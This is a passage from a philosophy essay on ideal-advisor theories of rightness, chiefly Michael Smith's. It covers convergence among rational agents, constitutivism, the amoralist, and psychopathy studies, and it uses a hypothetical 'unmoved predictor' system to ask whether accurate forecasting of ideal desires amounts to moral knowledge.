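Sobel extends his reply from welfare to reasons. He leaves open whether a subjectivist theory could capture moral values, because Enoch's challenge is to justify idealization on subjectivism's own terms. Kauppinen sees no prospect of extending the reply to moral value.

That seems too pessimistic about Smith's theory, at least in part. For Smith, right acts are one kind of act we have reason to do. So if accurate understanding gives a desire more authority over our reasons, it should also affect which acts are right. Ana is reluctant to report the mistake partly because she wrongly believes it is harmless, so staying silent would not give her what she wants. This gives Smith some reason to correct her belief and to have her imagine the injury properly.

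But a moral theory must account for what the options would be like for other people. I suggested that the reluctant diner's forecast could leave out her digestion because it won't be part of her experience. By the same reasoning, Ana's forecast could leave out the customer's pain if Ana would never see or hear about it. We could require her to understand what each option would be like for everyone it affects, but then we would have to explain why other people's experiences belong in the forecast when the facts about digestion do not.

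Accurate understanding doesn't make people impartial, either. Ana may fully understand what an injury would mean for a stranger and still care more about her friend's job. She wants to protect him, and she wants that outcome as it really is. So Sobel's reply doesn't support the impartiality that Firth and Railton require, or explain why Smith's advisor must make her loyalty consistent with what she wants from strangers.

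Smith may have another argument. Sobel mentions a reply in the spirit of Hume, on which desires cannot be true or false but reason can still influence them by supplying facts, and he suggests that Smith may have had it in mind. On this view, someone whose desires take account of all the facts is more rational, and it isn't ad hoc to give authority to what we would want if we were more rational. Sobel sets the reply aside because it would favour giving people as many true beliefs as possible, whereas Williams required only the absence of false beliefs and Lewis required only full imagination. The reply could also justify requiring coherent desires, if having them is part of being rational.

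Hallvard Lillehammer objects that this defence relies on the idea of being more rational, which is already normative. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain all normative facts in non-normative terms. Smith could reply that he has described rationality without using words such as "right" or "reason". But if coherence is just a pattern among desires, we can still ask why desires that fit the pattern should have authority over those that don't.

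Unlike Sobel's theory, Smith's needs idealization to remove disagreements between people as well as their mistakes. For Sobel, if two people understand an option equally well but want different things, it may simply be good for one and not the other. Smith can't accept a similar result about rightness, which he takes to be objective. Fully rational people might agree because they all see the same independent moral truth, in which case the unmoved predictor's forecasts would indicate that truth as a good watch indicates the time. Smith needs a different explanation, on which rationality itself leads people to the same desires.

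## Whether fully rational people would want the same things

On Smith's definition, nothing is right unless fully rational people converge, meaning that they would all have the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. If Ana's fully rational self would want her to report her friend's mistake, but her friend's fully rational self would want Ana to keep quiet, neither act is right.

### Why agreement among actual people is not enough

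Suppose everyone alive wanted only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. They would agree about what to do, but Smith thinks their agreement would be too accidental to make morality objective. They might just as easily have wanted only as many statues as possible, and then different acts would have been right. Smith therefore requires agreement among all *possible* beings whose desires survive rational criticism, including beings who start out wanting very different things from us.

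Nathan Howard, writing in the Belgrade Philosophical Annual's issue on Smith's book, compares the alternative to etiquette. Two groups may have different codes of manners. If a member of one group calls a remark rude and a member of the other denies it, both can be correct, because each means "rude by our code". On Smith's reading of Williams, claims about what is desirable are similarly relative to each person's ends. Smith rejects this view because he thinks people who argue about what someone has reason to do are really disagreeing.

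Some critics deny that moral argument depends on so much agreement. In *Michael Smith and the daleks* (1999), Lenman argues that we can take our moral commitments seriously even if we can justify them only to people who already share some of our concerns. If Ana and her friend both care about their customers, they can argue about whether to report the mistake without expecting every possible rational being to share that concern. Smith replied in *The Non-arbitrariness of Reasons* (1999) that Lenman's criticisms miss their target and rest on an implausible view. I think Lenman is right that people can argue fruitfully from shared concerns. But this gives them no answer to someone who lacks those concerns, and Smith wants morality to apply to that person too.

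### Wanting the same thing

It is also unclear what fully rational people would have to agree on. Two runners who both want to win a race want the same thing in one sense, but only one of them can get it. Smith allowed in 1994 that a father on a beach may have a special reason to save his own drowning child, even if he could save two strangers instead. In Howard's version, a second parent's child is also drowning, and there is only one life preserver. Each parent seems to have a special reason to save their own child.

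Each parent's special reason to save their own child is hard to explain if fully rational people all want the same outcome. Either they would be equally happy for either child to survive, in which case neither parent has a special reason, or they would prefer that one child survive, in which case the other parent has no such reason. Howard's solution is that fully rational people agree about the value of certain *aims*. Everyone can agree that the aim a parent would express as "that I save my child" is worth pursuing, but only that parent can have it. The parents may then compete for the life preserver without disagreeing about what is worth wanting.

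If this works, convergence is less demanding than it first appears. Ana could have a reason to protect her friend that a colleague who barely knows him lacks, even if she and the colleague agree about the value of loyalty. The harder problem is to explain why fully rational people should agree about the value of loyalty, or of anything else.

### The argument from moral debate

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith expected agreement to come from moral argument. He thinks it is incoherent to judge something desirable without desiring it, so an argument that changes a rational person's beliefs about what is desirable should also change her desires. Suppose Ana thinks injuries matter only when they happen to people from her own country. If she finds she cannot defend this distinction, she should give it up and begin to care about foreign customers too.

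Smith thought that such arguments would improve over time, especially as the influence of religion declined and people became better at critical thinking. He expected people to abandon convictions that no good argument supported. Their beliefs about what is desirable would then converge, which would make their desires converge too. At the limit, ideal reasoners would have the same beliefs and desires.

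Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argues that Smith justified neither the claim that reasons depend on fully rational people's desires converging nor the claim that we can be fairly confident they would converge. The second claim is doubtful because two people can both have coherent desires that differ greatly. One might care most about scholarship and the other about athletic achievement, without either being confused. Smith now says that people want very different things without any apparent lack of coherence, generality or unity in their desires.

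### The successful criminal

The philosopher Gilbert Harman gives a more troubling example, a successful criminal who sees no reason not to harm or rob people outside his organization. As *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* describes him, he has not overlooked any evidence or made a mistake in reasoning, and he isn't weak-willed. He understands the usual arguments for leaving outsiders alone but isn't moved by them.

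Even one such person would seriously damage Smith's theory. Smith requires all fully rational people to agree, so if the criminal really is fully rational, there is no consensus against robbing outsiders, and on Smith's definition it isn't right for anyone to refrain. The problem remains even if no such criminal exists, because Smith's claim covers every possible rational being.

Smith replied in 1994 that the criminal is intellectually arrogant, since he holds on to an opinion that nearly everyone else rejects. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this reply is inadequate. We can imagine a humbler criminal, who listens to his critics, takes seriously that he might be wrong and checks his reasoning again. If he still doesn't care about outsiders, we can't call him arrogant just because he hasn't changed his mind. That would assume that a modest person would have been persuaded,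 which is what Smith was trying to show.

### Shinger and Shcanlon

Smith came to accept a version of this problem. His 2024 article imagines two philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Both are excellent reasoners. Each studies the other's premises, finds what seem to be good grounds for rejecting them, and makes his own beliefs and desires stable and coherent. They end up with different desires because Shinger becomes a utilitarian and Shcanlon becomes a contractualist, who thinks roughly that right acts are those permitted by principles no one could reasonably reject.

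We might say that at least one of them isn't an ideal reasoner because he started from bad premises. But we then have to explain what makes a premise bad. Smith cannot give the obvious answer, that bad premises lead people away from the truth about what is desirable. On his theory, that truth depends on what ideal reasoners would agree to desire, so he would be using it to pick out the reasoners who are supposed to establish it.

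In 1994 he tried to avoid the circle by excluding reasoners who were guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now concedes that he never explained what these faults were without presupposing which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach. He calls the book's attempt to show that anything is desirable "a failure". He also sees why some readers have used the book to argue that there are no moral facts, since that conclusion is hard to avoid if morality requires convergence and we have no reason to expect it.

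### What an ideal agent would have to want

Smith's new argument starts from the idea of an agent rather than from anyone's moral convictions. An agent is a being that has desires and acts on its beliefs about how to satisfy them. Smith borrows Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that some kinds of thing have a built-in standard of quality. If you know what a toaster is, you know roughly what makes one toaster better than another. Smith thinks the same is true of agents.

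Sharks and magpies are agents in this sense, but Smith thinks only more sophisticated agents have normative reasons, because only they can understand that failing to act on a reason leaves them open to criticism. The best agents have the greatest capacity to do what they have most reason to do. They must also do it robustly, meaning that they would still have succeeded if things had gone differently.

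Smith uses robustness to choose between theories of what people have reason to do. Other things being equal, he prefers theories that explain as much as their rivals with fewer assumptions, and theories on which ideal agents act on their reasons more robustly.

On the first theory, which is inspired by Hume, what you have reason to do depends on what you would want if your own desires were coherent and you knew how to satisfy them. Smith adds that an ideal agent has the self-control to do what she thinks she has most reason to do, even when she is tempted not to.

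Suppose a novelist wants above all to finish her book this year and doesn't care about next year. She can finish it by taking a drug that will ruin her mind next year. On the Humean theory, she may have most reason to take it, even though it will leave her unable to act on her reasons later. Self-control doesn't protect her, because it only helps her do what she thinks she has most reason to do now. Similarly, if a rival has coherent desires and wants to lock her in a cellar, he may have most reason to do so, and self-control will only help him do it.

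A Humean can stipulate that an ideal agent's desires fit together over time. He can also stipulate that other people have desires that fit with hers, that she is powerful enough to dominate them, or that they cannot reach her. But Smith thinks her success would then be fragile, because a small change in circumstances could destroy it.

The second theory says that an agent is defective if she lacks either of two desires:

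1. She must want all agents to have the capacities to satisfy their desires and to learn how to do so. Smith calls this wanting everyone to be helped.
2. She must want not to interfere with anyone's use of these capacities, except where their use would itself involve interfering with others.

On this theory, the novelist has a reason not to interfere with her future self even if she doesn't care about next year, and the rival has a reason not to lock her up. Both can use self-control to act on these reasons. Smith also specifies that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. Their success would therefore survive more changes than on the Humean theory. Since neither theory assumes anything beyond natural facts, Smith concludes that this theory is better.

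Having these two desires is part of being ideal, so all possible ideal agents share them. This convergence is much more limited than the one Smith defended in 1994, because ideal agents may want quite different things in the rest of their lives. Smith now thinks he was wrong to require that they agree on those things too, since these differences allow people to choose how to live. Shinger and Shcanlon can also resume their debate, starting from these two reasons instead of the moral claims each was already sure of.

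### Does robustness lead to concern for others?

Smith's earlier versions of the argument begin with a conflict within one person's mind. Davis (2016) explains in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* that someone may want to hold a certain belief whatever the evidence. Suppose a shopkeeper wants to believe that his business is thriving. A good agent should be good at both satisfying his desires and knowing the world, but if the shopkeeper is very good at satisfying this desire, he will be bad at knowing the world. He would be more coherent if he also had a stronger desire not to interfere with his own thinking. Smith extends this desire first to the shopkeeper's future thinking and then to other people's.

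In *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, Bukoski (2016) questions both extensions. Bukoski points out that a good missile destroys itself in doing its job, and asks why a good agent should have to preserve her capacities indefinitely. Bukoski also objects that Smith treats a person's relation to others as like her relation to her future self, a comparison that someone who doubts morality has no reason to accept.

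Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, defends Smith on both points. A missile only has to keep working until it hits its target, but an agent's job has no such end. People who want to look after their friends are never finished, so they need their capacities for as long as they keep doing it. Everyone also depends on other people, and nobody can be certain whom she will need in future. If an ideal agent must be ready for anything that might happen, she can't safely leave anyone out of her concern.

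The reply about missiles seems good to me, but the reply about other people is weaker. Harman's criminal might someday need help from a stranger he could rob today, but the stranger might also give evidence against him. Lindeman acknowledges in a note that by helping another agent I may help someone who later hinders me, and that Smith has to explain why this doesn't count as undermining myself. If anyone might turn out to be either useful or dangerous, the criminal's uncertainty about the future doesn't clearly favour helping everyone.

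Smith's 2024 version deals with this danger by placing ideal agents among other ideal agents, who won't use their capacities against one another. But the criminal lives among rivals and police officers. He can accept that concern for everyone would suit a community of ideal agents and still ask why he should be judged by what suits them. There may also be a third theory on which ideal agents act on their reasons even more robustly. Smith says he has not shown in this article that his theory is the best.

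### Why care about being a good agent?

David Enoch objects more generally to constitutivism, which derives norms from the nature of agency. Even if agents must have certain aims, he asks, why should anyone care about being an agent? Someone might be content to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks those aims. In *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails* (2020), Enoch argues that Smith's version is also open to this objection.

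The criminal could put the objection slightly differently. He has desires and acts on them, so he is already an agent by Smith's minimal standard, but he may ask why he should want to be a *good* one. Davis reports that Smith also counts burglars as a kind with a built-in standard. A burglar who wakes the household is a bad burglar, but this alone gives him no reason to practise being quieter. The criminal can't stop being an agent as easily as a burglar can change his profession, but being unable to leave a kind doesn't obviously give anyone a reason to be a good member of it.

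Smith's answer relies on his account of reasons, which says that we have reason to do what our ideal selves would want us to do. If all ideal selves would want us not to interfere with others, then the criminal has a reason not to interfere, whether or not he cares about being a good agent. Bukoski objects that this uses "ideal" in two senses. The ideal self in Smith's account of reasons is fully rational, while the ideal agent in the new argument is an excellent example of its kind. Smith has to show that a fully rational person would have the desires of an excellent agent.

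Lindeman tries to supply the connection. Smith's fully rational person must be well informed because an ignorant person could desire the right things only by luck. Someone who lacks the desire to protect her own thinking also depends on luck, since she might ruin her judgement to get something else she wants. So full rationality should include that desire as well as full information. This is a good reason to think the shopkeeper is not fully rational, but a much weaker one in the case of the criminal, who may guard his own judgement very carefully while damaging other people's.

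Enoch thinks Smith's appeal to the nature of reasons gives a verbal answer to a substantive question. If someone asks why we should care about the function of agency, it doesn't help much to be told that this is what "reason" means. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, replies that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers have overestimated the objection, because both sides have misunderstood where the norms of agency get their authority. *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) still treats Enoch's challenge as one constitutivists have to meet.

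I find Paakkunainen's point convincing. You can be required to have consistent beliefs without having a reason to be the sort of creature that has beliefs. But the comparison helps Smith only if indifference to strangers is a failure of agency the way contradicting yourself is a failure of belief. The criminal's best defence is to deny this, which he can do without calling himself a shmagent.

### Which moral requirements follow?

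If Smith's argument succeeds, it shows that everyone has a reason to help and a reason not to interfere, but these reasons can conflict. Davis considers someone who decides to take a drug that may impair his ability to think. Stopping him interferes with what he wants now, but letting him take it fails to protect his capacities for later. Davis argues that not interfering should take priority. On the stronger version of this view, not interfering is always required, while helping is required only sometimes.

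The two reasons also differ from many people's idea of morality, because they concern people's capacities to learn and to satisfy their desires, not directly how happy people are. Bukoski thinks the resulting morality departs too far from ordinary moral views to be plausible.

A serious injury could damage a customer's capacities, so Ana has a reason to prevent it. But reporting the mistake would frustrate her friend's desire to keep his job, which may count as interfering. Smith's exception might allow her to interfere if her friend could keep his job only by putting customers in danger. But if the danger is small, or the company would probably find the mistake anyway, the two reasons alone don't determine what she should do.

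Smith accepts that the content and weight of these reasons are extremely vague. He suggests philosophers may be able to make them more precise, but expects people will still need to agree on social rules. One community might then require everyone to report dangerous mistakes, while another lets friends warn each other privately first. If both rules respect the two basic reasons, the right thing for Ana to do could depend on which community she belongs to. That is compatible with objectivity as Smith understands it, provided the local rules count as part of her circumstances. But her ideal self's desires would then determine what is right for her to do only in combination with facts about what other people have agreed.

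### Whose ideal self should the system predict?

If all fully rational people would want the same things, the unmoved predictor could determine whether Ana should report by forecasting what anyone's ideal self would want her to do in her situation. The forecast would be the same for Ana, her friend, her manager and even Harman's criminal.

But the system couldn't establish this agreement by surveying people. Even if it predicted the ideal desires of everyone alive and found no disagreement, that might be an accident, like the agreement of the people who all wanted pleasure. To rule this out, the system would need an argument that covers all possible rational beings, such as Smith's argument from agency. That argument would establish that everyone has a reason not to interfere without the survey.

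A prediction of disagreement would also be hard to interpret. If the system correctly predicted that Shinger and Shcanlon would never agree, this would count against convergence only if both were ideal reasoners. The system would need a standard for deciding whether they were, and if that standard depended on who had reached the correct moral conclusions, it would face the same circularity as Smith.

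On Smith's more limited view, part of the forecast would be the same for everyone. Every ideal self would want customers to keep their capacities and want not to interfere with other people. The system would have to predict the rest separately for each person, because ideal agents can have different personal goals. Where the shared reasons are too vague to decide a case, the system would also need to know the local rules.

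If fully rational people's desires do not converge at all, the system can make many accurate forecasts and still not give Ana a single answer. It might predict that her ideal self would want her to report and that her friend's ideal self, who knows just as much, would want her to stay silent. We could then conclude that reporting is right relative to Ana and wrong relative to her friend. If the two argued about it, both could be correct, just as people with different codes of manners can both be correct when they disagree about whether a remark was rude.

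The system could consult a group instead, but it would need a way to pick the right one. Suppose the ideal selves of 12 of the company's 20 employees would want Ana to stay silent, while those of 180 of its 200 customers would want her to report. The count is 12 to 8 for silence among the employees, but 188 to 32 for reporting if we include the customers. Both counts are correct, and neither settles which group should decide. The system could predict how the ideal selves would answer that question too, but the employees' ideal selves might choose the employees, while the customers' might choose everyone.

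## The case that an unmoved predictor knows what is right

Suppose that all fully rational people would want the same things, and that an act is right because they would want it done. If Smith is correct about this, there is a simple argument that the unmoved predictor has moral knowledge:

1. The fact that it is right for Ana to report the mistake is the fact that she would want herself to report it if she were fully rational.
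2. The system believes that she would want this. Its belief is true and comes from a reliable method.
3. A true belief that comes from a reliable method is knowledge.
4. So the system knows that Ana would want herself to report the mistake if she were fully rational.
5. So the system knows that it is right for Ana to report the mistake.

Strictly, step 1 should add that reporting is an act of the moral kind, but we can assume that the system knows this too.

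None of the steps depends on what the system wants. This is surprising, because Smith designed his theory partly to explain why moral judgements move us. But the theory ties rightness to the desires of an ideal self, and we can know what someone would want without wanting it ourselves. A travel agent may know that a customer would love Norway and not care whether she goes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, believing that an antibiotic will cure an infection doesn't by itself move anyone to take it.

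Smith's practicality requirement doesn't by itself block the argument, because it allows an irrational person to judge an act right without being motivated to do it. To deny that the system has moral knowledge, an internalist needs a stronger claim about what moral judgement involves.

### Clark Kent and Superman

The argument has a gap between steps 4 and 5. In the Superman stories, the reporter Lois Lane knows that her colleague Clark Kent is in the room. Clark Kent is Superman, so the fact that Clark is in the room is the same fact as Superman being in the room. But Lois doesn't know that Superman is in the room, because she doesn't know they are the same man. Similarly, the system could know Ana's ideal desires without knowing what is right, because it might not know that facts about one are facts about the other.

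To close the gap, we have to add that the system knows that the right thing for Ana to do is what she would want if she were fully rational. So it needs some concept of rightness. How much more it needs depends on how we come to know that ideal desires and rightness are connected.

Smith presents the connection between ideal desires and rightness as part of the concept of rightness. If you know that Tom is your mother's brother, and you know what an uncle is, you can work out that Tom is your uncle without learning anything more about him. A system with a concept of rightness might work out what is right from its predictions of ideal desires in the same way, by reflection alone.

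One could go further and say that there is no gap, because thinking about what Ana would want if she were fully rational just is thinking about what is right for her. This is hard to accept, since Copp understands both ideas and denies that they coincide. Smith can reply that an analysis may be correct without being obvious, which would explain how Copp could be mistaken. But then the system could also have both concepts and fail to connect them.

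For Railton, the connection is more like the discovery that water is H2O. He identifies rightness with what is rational from the social point of view, and reflecting on the word "right" won't establish this. The system would need evidence, such as evidence about how people use moral words and what explains their moral beliefs. It would also have to know about everyone's interests, not just Ana's ideal desires.

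So the system needs to learn more on Railton's theory than on Smith's to know what is right, but evidence can teach it all of this, and it can gather evidence without wanting anything. On Smith's theory, an internalist may object that no one can have the concept of rightness without ever having felt some motivation to do what is right.

An earlier version of Smith's theory, in his paper in the symposium by Smith and colleagues, raises another difficulty. It says that an act is right if the person would desire to do it after deliberating in accordance with certain principles of reason. One of his examples is that if you can relieve someone's pain, doing so is desirable, other things being equal. To predict the result of such deliberation, the system has to model someone who follows the correct principles. It could do this without accepting them, just as a historian can work out what a medieval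 law required. But if the system had to find the correct principles for itself, it would need to know what is desirable before it could make predictions. Its accuracy would then depend on moral knowledge it already had. If its programmers supplied the principles, the system might not know that they were correct.

### Is a forecast a belief?

According to step 2, the system has a belief. We can learn from a barometer that a storm is coming, but the barometer doesn't know this, because it doesn't believe anything. If the system is just a very complicated barometer, Ana could gain moral knowledge by consulting it, but the system would have none.

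Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, distinguish two aims an engineer might have: to build a machine with mental states such as beliefs and desires, or to reproduce some human abilities without assuming that the machine has any mental states. Accurate prediction would be enough for the second aim, but the argument for moral knowledge depends on achieving at least part of the first.

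How a system uses its forecasts could be evidence that they are beliefs. Suppose one system stores a long list of questions and answers, including the answer that a fully rational Ana would want to report the mistake. The list gives the same answer even if she has already corrected the mistake. A second system changes its forecast when given this information. If it is told instead that Ana's manager is on holiday, it infers that her ideal self would want her to tell the deputy. When two of its forecasts conflict, it revises one of them. The second system treats its forecasts much as people treat their beliefs.

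However, beliefs usually guide action as well as inference. If you believe that a shop sells milk and you want milk, you go to the shop. By definition, an unmoved predictor lacks only the desire that people do what their ideal advisors want, so it may have other desires. If it wants to answer questions accurately, its beliefs can guide what it says. If it wants nothing at all, it has no desires for beliefs to combine with, and anyone who thinks that a belief must be able to guide action will doubt that it has any beliefs. But this doubt applies equally to its beliefs about the weather, so it gives us no special reason to deny that the system has moral knowledge if we accept that it knows when it will rain.

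### Does reliability make it knowledge?

Philosophers who accept something like step 3 are called reliabilists. In a well-known objection to their view, Laurence BonJour describes Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day it leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Many people think that Norman doesn't know this, because from his own point of view the belief is no better supported than a hunch.

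The system would be in Norman's position if it made accurate forecasts without any reason to trust them. Nobody can observe a fully rational Ana, so the system can't check its forecasts about her the way a weather forecaster can check each forecast the next day. It could test itself on smaller improvements. For example, it might predict how 100 people will change their minds when they learn certain facts, then tell them the facts and find that it was right about 95 of them. This would be good evidence that it can predict the effects of small improvements, but full rationality is far outside the range it tested, and its forecasts might be less accurate there.

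Reliabilists can reply that Norman's case misleads us, and that young children know many things without any evidence that their eyesight is reliable. But they still have to say which questions a method must answer reliably. Suppose the system faces 1,000 moral questions, of which 950 are easy, such as whether to torture someone for fun. It gets all the easy ones right and guesses on the other 50, getting half of them right, so it is right 97.5% of the time. If Ana's choice between her friend and her customers is one of the 50, the system doesn't know what she should do, even if its guess is correct. To know that, it must be reliable about cases like hers.

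### When ideal desires are only a sign

If ideal desires only track rightness, step 1 is false, but the system may still be able to use its prediction as evidence of what is right.

There are now two possible sources of error. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time about what Ana's ideal self wants, ideal selves are right 90% of the time about what they should want, and the two kinds of error are independent. On a yes-or-no question, the system's conclusion about rightness will be correct if both are right or if both are wrong, since two errors cancel out. The chance of this is (0.95 × 0.9) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.86. If ideal desires constitute rightness, the second kind of error is impossible, and the chance stays at 0.95.

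Frank and Klincewicz compare a machine that detects independent moral facts to a microscope. Such a machine might detect things that people tend to miss. For example, our willingness to help each person in need often falls as the number of people in need grows, and a machine could be free of this distortion. But they point out that it is hard to check whether the machine works. We would have to compare its answers with our own values, principles and judgements about cases, and it isn't clear when we should trust the machine over our own careful conclusions.

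They contrast the microscope with a machine that simulates how people form moral judgements, flaws included, which they liken to a weather-forecasting model. The unmoved predictor also simulates people, but without their flaws. If ideal desires constitute rightness, a correct simulation of an ideal person is also a correct account of what is right. But if they only track rightness, the simulation is more like a microscope, and we need some reason to trust it as a guide to what is right.

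### Recognizing a rule without embracing it

Externalists think that the system's indifference doesn't count against its having moral knowledge. Foot's comparison between morality and etiquette supports them. If a man wants to go home, we may tell him that he should catch the noon train, but we take this back if he stops wanting to go home. When a man has been cruel, we still say that he should have been kind, even if kindness would have served none of his desires or interests. Rules of etiquette also apply to people regardless of their desires or interests.

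A person can therefore recognize a rule of etiquette without embracing it. He may know how etiquette requires him to answer a letter written in the third person and not want to answer it that way. Given Foot's argument, internalists need to explain why moral rules should be different. If they aren't, the system could recognize that Ana should report the mistake without caring whether she does.

Smith accepts the distinction between recognizing a rule and embracing it but thinks morality differs from etiquette. Foot suggested that moral people might be like the citizens of Leningrad, who defended their city during the siege because they loved it. Smith replies that a Leningrader needn't think a Berliner is making a mistake by loving Berlin instead, whereas we do think people who care nothing for justice are making a mistake. In his view, a moral judgement is about what anyone would have reason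 to do, not just what a local code demands.

An expert on etiquette knows only what a particular code requires, whereas the unmoved predictor knows what every fully rational person would want Ana to do, which on Smith's account is what a moral judgement is about. So even if moral knowledge requires more than knowing a code, the system's knowledge may be enough.

David Brink, an externalist, defends the possibility of the amoralist, someone who makes a moral judgement and is unmoved by it. He objects that internalism rules out such a person by definition. Yet people do seem to ask, "I know it's wrong, but why should I care?" We may find the question disturbing, but we don't usually think the person asking is confused about what "wrong" means. Internalists typically reply that such a person is using "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong.

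Sigrún Svavarsdóttir gives a more detailed case in *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation* (1999). Virginia has risked her social position to help a stranger who faces political persecution. Patrick could help someone in the same situation with almost no sacrifice, and Virginia urges him to. He agrees that he has a moral obligation to help but says he can't be bothered. When she presses him, he says the sacrifice isn't the issue and he just doesn't care to concern himself with such things. He shows no regret afterwards.

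Patrick might be insincere or depressed, or he might be hiding some slight motivation. Or he might mean what he says and not care. Svavarsdóttir argues that we should choose the explanation that best fits what he says and does, as we would for any other question about someone's mind. An internalist who rules out the last explanation in advance needs an argument for doing so. In her view, people who act on their moral judgements do so because they want to be moral, and Patrick lacks this desire.

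If Patrick knows that he ought to help, then knowing what is right doesn't require caring about it. But Patrick, unlike the unmoved predictor, grew up among people who praised and blamed him, and he presumably wants many things for himself. His example shows at most that someone with an otherwise ordinary human mind can know what is right and be indifferent to it.

### Evidence from psychopathy

Philosophers have often looked to psychopaths for real examples of amoralists. Psychopathy is a personality disorder that psychologists associate with callousness, dishonesty and a lack of guilt. If psychopaths can tell right from wrong but don't care, their existence would seem to support externalism.

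Much of the early evidence comes from a test that psychologists first used with children. Children as young as three distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. They say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would be wrong even with the teacher's permission.

In 1995, the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopaths were more likely than other offenders to fail to draw this distinction. Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, points out how little evidence Blair had. He tested ten psychopaths, all white men confined in a treatment facility, and only six failed to draw the distinction. Blair had expected them to treat moral rules as mere conventions, but they treated conventions as moral rules, perhaps because they hoped to convince the staff that they had reformed.

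Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, tried to remove offenders' incentive to condemn every act in order to make a good impression. They gave 109 offenders a list of acts and, according to Levy (2013) in *Psychopaths and blame*, told them that half were wrong regardless of the rules. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

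Levy thinks this test changed the question. Blair asked offenders what they themselves thought was wrong, whereas Aharoni and colleagues asked what ordinary people would think, which someone can answer correctly without agreeing. An anthropologist, for example, may know which acts a community calls wrong but believe the community is mistaken. Levy adds that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the offenders' answers, and that those who scored higher on the emotional traits of psychopathy did somewhat worse. He suggests that clever offenders had learned how other people use moral language. He thinks such learning falls well short of moral knowledge, because knowing that something is wrong requires believing that it is.

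Levy's objection does not seem to apply to the unmoved predictor, although this system also predicts other people's attitudes. The offenders were predicting the opinions of ordinary people, who can be mistaken about what is right. On Smith's account, fully rational people cannot all be mistaken about it, because what they would want is what makes an act right. A correct prediction of what they would want therefore describes a moral fact, although the system still has to recognize it as one.

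Two other studies separate questions that the sorting test combines. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment that presented American online workers with moral dilemmas and asked some whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students said whether certain acts, including harming someone to prevent a greater harm, would be acceptable and whether they would do them. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to harm someone for this reason but no more likely to call it acceptable. This looks like a gap between judgement and motivation, although the students were only imagining what they would do.

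Reviews have found that psychopathy is at most weakly related to moral judgement. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants in total. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions in dilemmas and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. These correlations mean that psychopathy accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the decisions and about 1% in the reasoning. Even the larger correlation may have little to do with ignorance of right and wrong, because the "unusual" decision is to sacrifice one person to save several, which utilitarians think is often right.

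Sackris also cites a 2020 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths, which covered 25 years of research and concluded that psychopaths seem as capable of moral judgement as other people. Sackris says every attempt to replicate Blair's 1995 result has failed. Levy is more cautious. He describes a study of adolescents in which those high in psychopathy could tell moral rules from conventional ones but could not reliably say which rules an authority could set aside.

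### Why psychopaths are a poor model for the system

These studies would support externalism more strongly if psychopaths had no moral motivation at all, because internalists claim only that moral judgement brings some motivation, which other desires can outweigh. A man who judges that robbery is wrong and robs a shop anyway may have felt slightly reluctant. Neither his crime nor a high score for psychopathy shows that he was unmoved.

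Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired*, argues that researchers have too often assumed that psychopaths have no emotions. He thinks it more likely that they feel some emotions, such as fear, less strongly than other people do. Even this may exaggerate the difference. Larsen and three colleagues later reviewed 66 studies of empathy covering 5,711 people. According to Palo Alto University's summary, *When Does a Man Become a Monster*, 89% of the 1,672 reported effects were not statistically significant. Small studies can miss real differences, but here the studies with more statistical power had a larger share of nonsignificant results.

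An unmoved predictor may have no desires, whereas psychopaths want money, comfort and freedom. Psychopaths also know what it is like to be hurt or cheated, and they learned moral words from people who used those words to praise and blame them. Any of this might help someone acquire moral concepts, and the predictor might have none of it. So even if every psychopath knew right from wrong, it wouldn't follow that the predictor could.

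Even if psychopaths lack moral knowledge, it would not follow that the system lacks it too. Blair thought that people learn which acts are morally wrong partly by responding to other people's distress. If he was right, someone who responds weakly to distress might learn badly. But the system could learn about the harm to Ana's customers in other ways, such as from accident reports and from what injured people say about their lives.

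## The case that moral judgement requires motivation

Suppose Ana and her colleague Ben each find a dangerous mistake at work. Each believes that they would want themselves to report it if they were fully rational. Ana wants to report it, but Ben has no desire to. Smith uses a pair like this to argue for the practicality requirement, under which Ben would be irrational. In a passage that Strandberg quotes, Smith says that the person with the matching desire has a more coherent mind. Ben lacks a desire that he thinks he would have if his desires were fully informed and coherent. Smith counts this as a kind of incoherence, even if Ben is wrong about what he would want.

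### Is Ben irrational?

Russ Shafer-Landau doubts this, as Lyons (2015) explains in *Smith's Incoherence Argument for Moral Rationalism*. Ben's belief and his indifference don't contradict each other, and he need not be neglecting the means to something he wants. He does fall short of a standard he accepts, but he may be mistaken about what it requires.

Smith replied in 2001 with a comparison to belief. Suppose you believe one claim, and also believe that the most coherent way of adding to it would include a second. You are more coherent if you accept the second claim than if you reject it or have no opinion about it. Smith thinks the same is true of Ben. Given what Ben believes about his fully rational self, he would be more coherent if he wanted to report the mistake than if he were indifferent or averse to reporting it.

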